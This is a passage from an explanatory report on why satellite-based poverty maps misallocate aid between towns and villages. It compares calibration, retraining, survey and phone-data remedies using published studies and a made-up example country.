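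Correcting the predictions for towns with one increasing function and those for villages with another can change how towns rank against villages, and therefore each group's share of the aid. The order within each group stays the same. Changing that order requires a retrained model or new information about the places.

### Undoing regression to the mean

In their 2025 paper, Pettersson and colleagues propose two corrections for predictions that are too close to the average. Both use survey data that the map's developers already have. Linear calibration starts from the straight line ŷ = k·y + m, fitted on surveyed places that the model did not train on, and inverts it:

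corrected ŷ = (ŷ − m) / k

Because k is positive, this is the same increasing function of the prediction for every place, so it does not change the order of a ranked list.

Dividing the predictions by k changes the result for a programme that helps every place below a fixed level of wealth, but not always for the better. The correction restores the scale of the predictions but also magnifies their random errors. Suppose wealth across 1,000 places follows a single bell curve, the map's R² and k are both 0.75, and 200 places are truly below the programme's line. About 166 places fall below the line on the uncorrected predictions, and about 233 on the corrected ones. The correction also lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.67.

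The second method, Tweedie's correction, uses the density p of the predictions, which is high where many places have similar values:

corrected ŷ = (ŷ + σ² · d log p(ŷ)/dŷ) / k

Here σ² is the variance of the random error. The theory requires a separate density for each group being compared. In the paper, the groups are places that received a development project and places that did not. In the experiments, Pettersson and colleagues instead used a single density estimated from the training data, and set k to 1.

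The formula may be printed with the wrong sign, so it is worth checking before use. For a bell curve, the derivative is negative above the average and positive below it, so with k set to 1 the printed formula would pull predictions even closer together. In the published results the predictions move apart, so the calculations presumably subtracted the derivative term.

If a single density is used, the subtracted version also applies the same function to every place. It changes their order only where σ² times the second derivative of log p is greater than 1. This can happen in a deep dip in the density between a peak of villages and a peak of towns, but not on a bell curve. The cut-off for the poorest fifth usually lies well below such a dip, so the correction would mostly matter for a programme large enough to cover nearly all villages.

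With separate densities for towns and villages, the correction would push each prediction away from its own group's average. The gap between the groups would stay the same and the spread within them would grow, so aid would move to towns. In the made-up country of 640 villages and 360 towns, where 12 of the 200 poorest places are towns, model P would select about 8 towns instead of none. Model Q, which already selects too many towns, would select about 34 instead of 20. Pettersson and colleagues did not test this use.

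### Where these corrections work well

Pettersson and colleagues designed the two methods to estimate averages and the effects of aid projects. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over many places, but shrinkage doesn't. If k is 0.79, a project that raises wealth by 5 points appears to raise it by about 4.

They first tested this in a simulation with 51 known effects. An unbiased method would give a slope of 1 between estimated and true effects. Uncorrected predictions gave 0.54, linear calibration 1.01 and Tweedie's correction 0.995.

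The gains on African survey data were smaller. For the average wealth of local regions, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the typical error from 2.67 to 2.39 index points. In regions with at least 100 surveyed places, the slope was 0.99.

The researchers also compared areas with and without aid projects funded by China or the World Bank, using predicted wealth and then surveyed wealth. Tweedie's correction reduced the average difference between the two estimates from 0.69 to 0.57 points. These results support using the corrections for regional statistics or for evaluating a programme, but not for choosing which villages to pay.

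### Mean calibration

Mean calibration gives towns and villages separate corrections. Aiken and colleagues tested it in their ten-country study:

1. Using the surveyed training places, subtract the average prediction for towns from the average true wealth of towns. Do the same for villages.
2. Add each group's difference to all of its predictions, including those for places without a survey.
3. Rank all places by the new predictions.

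The correction moved aid towards villages in every country. All ten maps underestimated the wealth of towns on average and overestimated that of villages, so the correction always widened the predicted gap between them. The resulting shares of aid were often closer to the correct ones, and R² rose by up to 0.02.

In the Philippines and the United States, villages already got too much aid, so widening the gap can make the error worse. In Mexico, villages got slightly too little before the correction and too much after it.

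Mean calibration can overshoot, as it does with Model Q. The model's predicted gap and spread are both 0.70, while the true gap is 1.10 and the true spread is 0.85. Calibration lowers the villages' predictions by 0.14 and raises the towns' by 0.26, which restores the gap to 1.10 but leaves the spread at 0.70. The standardised gap therefore rises from 1.0 to about 1.6, past the true value of 1.29. The programme then selects about 193 villages, up from 180, when the correct number is 188.

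By the same equation, mean calibration allocates too much to villages whenever the predictions vary too little within groups. This is common, but the excess is often small because almost all of the poorest places in countries such as Honduras are rural. Mean calibration does not change model P's predictions, because their averages for towns and villages are already right.

A programme can avoid the overshoot by also stretching the predictions within each group to match the true spread, as in the earlier example with model P. If wealth follows a bell curve in each group, this gives the correct shares at every budget. Stretching requires a good estimate of how much wealth varies among towns and among villages, and it makes individual predictions somewhat less accurate. Aiken and colleagues tested only the simpler version, without stretching.

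### Threshold calibration

Threshold calibration leaves the predictions alone and sets a separate cut-off for each group:

1. Among the surveyed places, find the poorest fifth, or whatever share the programme can afford.
2. Work out what fraction of villages and what fraction of towns it includes. In the made-up country, these are 29.4 and 3.3 per cent.
3. Wherever the programme uses the map, select the 29.4 per cent of villages with the lowest predictions and the 3.3 per cent of towns with the lowest predictions.

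In all ten countries, the resulting rural share was statistically indistinguishable from the correct one. Aiken and colleagues point out that this is expected in their test, because the training and test places came from the same survey. Quotas based on an old survey, or one from another region, could be wrong.

A small survey could also make the quotas wrong. If interviewers visited a random quarter of the places in the made-up country, they would find three of the 12 poor towns on average, but they could easily find one or five. The programme would then reserve slots for 4 or 20 towns instead of 12. The quotas also apply to only one budget, so a programme that expands has to recalculate them.

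### Why both methods need true labels

Mean and threshold calibration both require knowing whether each place where the programme uses the map is urban or rural. Aiken and colleagues repeated their tests with urban and rural labels predicted from the same satellite images as wealth. With these labels, mean calibration brought no significant improvement in most countries, and threshold calibration did not reduce the errors. The researchers suggest that the predicted labels add little information because predicted wealth and predicted urbanisation are so closely related.

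The two models can also make the same mistake. Suppose a town has dirt roads and few large roofs. The wealth model underestimates its wealth, and the label model classifies it as a village. In the example with model Q, mean calibration would lower the town's predicted wealth by another 0.14 instead of raising it by 0.26. Under threshold calibration, the town would take one of the places reserved for villages.

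Better maps of urban areas might help, but their agreement with official labels is still limited. Kakooei, Bailie and colleagues (2024), in *A high resolution urban and rural settlement map of Africa*, used Landsat images, night lights and existing land-use maps to classify the continent in squares 10 metres wide. Their map matched the DHS labels 65 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It matched better than the existing global maps they compared it with. Some of the mismatch may come from the shifted positions of DHS clusters, or from the map's third class for unsettled land.

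A programme should therefore use the official list of towns and villages if there is one. If it has to use a map instead, it should first check the map's labels against official ones where these are known. It should check poor towns in particular, because a map can label most places correctly and still mislabel many poor towns.

### Why quotas don't improve the choice of places

The table shows what each correction does to model Q when the programme can fund 200 places. The last two columns give the number of selected places that are truly among the 200 poorest.

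| Correction | Villages selected | Towns selected | Poor villages reached | Poor towns reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 | 116 | 6 |
| Mean calibration | 193 | 7 | 122 | 3 |
| Threshold calibration | 188 | 12 | 120 | 4 |
| Perfect map | 188 | 12 | 188 | 12 |

Threshold calibration gives towns the right number of places, but only about 4 of the 12 towns it selects are truly poor. It reaches fewer poor towns than the uncorrected map because it selects fewer towns and is no better at identifying the poor ones. Mean calibration raises R² from 0.60 to 0.63 but reaches the fewest poor towns of all.

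Neither correction makes any difference for a programme that works only in towns or only in villages, because every candidate gets the same correction and their ranking stays the same.

### Retraining the model

Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, changed what the model minimises during training. They divided places into fifths by surveyed wealth and calculated B_j, the average error in each fifth j. They then added a penalty for the worst of the five:

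loss = mean squared error + λ · max B_j² + the usual penalty on large weights

A larger λ reduces bias among the poorest and richest places but increases overall error. Ratledge and colleagues chose the value that brought the slope between predicted and true wealth closest to 1. Their preferred model had an r² of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for their best models when this bias was ignored.

The aim was to measure how much connection to the electricity grid raised wealth in Ugandan communities. With the penalty, the estimated effect was 0.22 units of the wealth index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.37. Without it, the estimate was 0.13 and the interval included zero. The model with the penalty was therefore better for this purpose, although it was less accurate.

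When Pettersson and colleagues retested the method on African surveys, it brought the slope to 0.99 but lowered R² from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70. In their simulation, it raised the slope only from 0.54 to 0.64.

The penalty may do little for poor towns. Model P overestimates the wealth of the made-up country's 12 poor towns by 1.4 on average, but this adds less than 0.1 to the average error of the poorest fifth. A separate penalty for poor towns would target the problem directly, but it would be hard to apply because the model learns from small batches of places. Ratledge and colleagues used batches of 90, which in this country would contain about one poor town each.

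Another option is to train separate models for towns and villages. Neither model can then gain accuracy from the contrast between the two groups, so each has to learn what distinguishes places of the same kind. But ranking their combined predictions can give villages too much aid for the same reason as model P: the full gap remains, while the spread within each group shrinks. If both models explain a share R²_within of the variance, the standardised gap becomes

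D / √R²_within

With an R²_within of 0.25, this is twice the true gap. A programme that uses separate models should therefore combine them with threshold calibration.

Mislabelling a place also does more harm when towns and villages have separate models, because a model trained only on towns can be unreliable for villages. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, single-group intervals were similarly unreliable for other groups.

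Removing night lights from the inputs is unlikely to stop a model from relying on urbanisation. The ten-country maps used only daytime images, and in most of those countries the images still distinguished towns from villages very well.

### Fresh surveys for each group

If a programme can afford some new interviews, it can use them with prediction-powered inference to estimate the correction needed for calibration, as well as to audit a map. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls this correction a rectifier. For an average, the rectifier is the same quantity that mean calibration adds to the predictions. The programme can avoid relying on an old survey by estimating the rectifier separately for towns and villages in the area where it operates.

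The same method can set the quotas for threshold calibration. The programme starts with the share of all towns that the map puts below the poverty cut-off. It then adds the true share of surveyed towns below the cut-off and subtracts the share of surveyed towns that the map puts below it. Model P's map puts almost no towns below the cut-off, so the estimate depends entirely on the survey.

Estimating by group can also make the results more precise. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) tested this in simulations with two groups of equal size and 10,000 predictions. Estimating by group improved on both ordinary survey estimates and a version of the method that ignored the groups. The simulations included a case where the predictions had a different bias in each group, as poverty maps often do for towns and villages.

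Correcting predictions with a small new sample can still increase the error. In Pettersson and colleagues' comparison of aid projects, prediction-powered inference with 10 per cent new data had an average error of 0.73 points, compared with 0.69 for the uncorrected predictions. With more new data, the method did better than Tweedie's correction.

### Choosing where to survey

In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that collecting new training data where a model is weakest was not appreciably better than choosing households at random, in overall accuracy or in fairness between regions. They used phone records and a survey of 4,595 households in Togo to simulate a survey that grew in stages, running 50 simulations of each strategy. Some strategies favoured households whose predictions were most uncertain,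 and others favoured the regions where the model was least accurate.

The study compared regions, not towns and villages, and it used phone data instead of satellite images. Surveying more poor towns could still improve a map trained on very few of them. But the result suggests that a programme should test a small extra sample before paying for a large one, because more examples won't help much if the inputs don't distinguish a poor town from a comfortable one.

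New surveys can be more useful for deciding directly who qualifies. Pettersson and colleagues (2026) propose excluding neighbourhoods whose predictions are clearly above the poverty line, paying those clearly below it and surveying the rest. Measurements replace predictions in the surveyed neighbourhoods, so this method can correct which places are chosen within a group as well as each group's share.

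The first step can still exclude poor towns that look prosperous. A programme could limit wrongful exclusion separately for towns, but this takes more data than many countries have. The calibration survey would need at least 19 poor towns to guarantee a limit of 5 per cent while still excluding any towns, and the made-up country has only 12. The safer choice there is to survey a sample of towns whatever the map predicts.

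### Adding phone records

Phone records can add information that satellite images lack, such as how often people call and how far they travel. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues tried to identify the 25 poorest of the country's 331 larger divisions by their asset index. With their main model, they found 69 per cent using satellite and other geographic data, 67 per cent using phone records and 86 per cent using both. For the 100 poorest small divisions, the figures were 44, 34 and 55 per cent.

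The combined model also used extra features from Landsat images, so phone records may not explain the whole gain. The researchers did not report how much each source helped within urban divisions or within rural ones. Phone data are also less detailed in the countryside, where towers are further apart, and they omit people without phones.

*Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) reports separate results for urban and rural areas of Bangladesh. A model that combined phone and satellite data explained 78 per cent of the variation in wealth among urban areas and 66 per cent among rural ones, compared with 76 per cent nationally. The performance of models that used only one source depended more on the setting. Text message data were important in urban areas, while data on multimedia and video use were important in rural ones. These results support combining both sources and letting the model weight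 them differently for towns and villages.

A more flexible model without new data may achieve less, as Ru and colleagues found with spatial models in East Africa.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The right remedy depends on the cause of the error and on how the programme uses the map. In the table, "true labels" means reliable urban or rural labels for every place the programme might select.

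| Diagnosis | Remedy | Data needed | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional averages or project effects are too close together | Linear calibration or Tweedie's correction | Surveyed places kept out of training | Corrected averages still differ from the survey by too much in poor or rich regions |
| The predicted gap between towns and villages is too small, but the spread within each is about right | Mean calibration | True labels and each group's average wealth | Villages' share rises above the correct one |
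| The spread within towns and villages is too small | Match each group's average and spread, or use threshold calibration | True labels, plus each group's average and spread or its share of the poorest places | Shares are right, but few of the selected towns are poor |
| Shares are wrong and the cause is unclear | Threshold calibration | True labels and a recent survey of both groups | A new survey gives different quotas |
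| The map is moving to a new area | Prediction-powered inference by group, then calibration | A new random sample of towns and villages | The estimates are too uncertain to set quotas |
| The map ranks places badly within a group | Phone records or other new inputs, with separate models if useful | New data and surveyed places for testing | Recall within the group doesn't rise |
| Many places are too close to the poverty line to classify | Survey those places, plus a sample of the towns the map would exclude | Money for interviews before payments start | Interviewers find poor towns among those the map would exclude |
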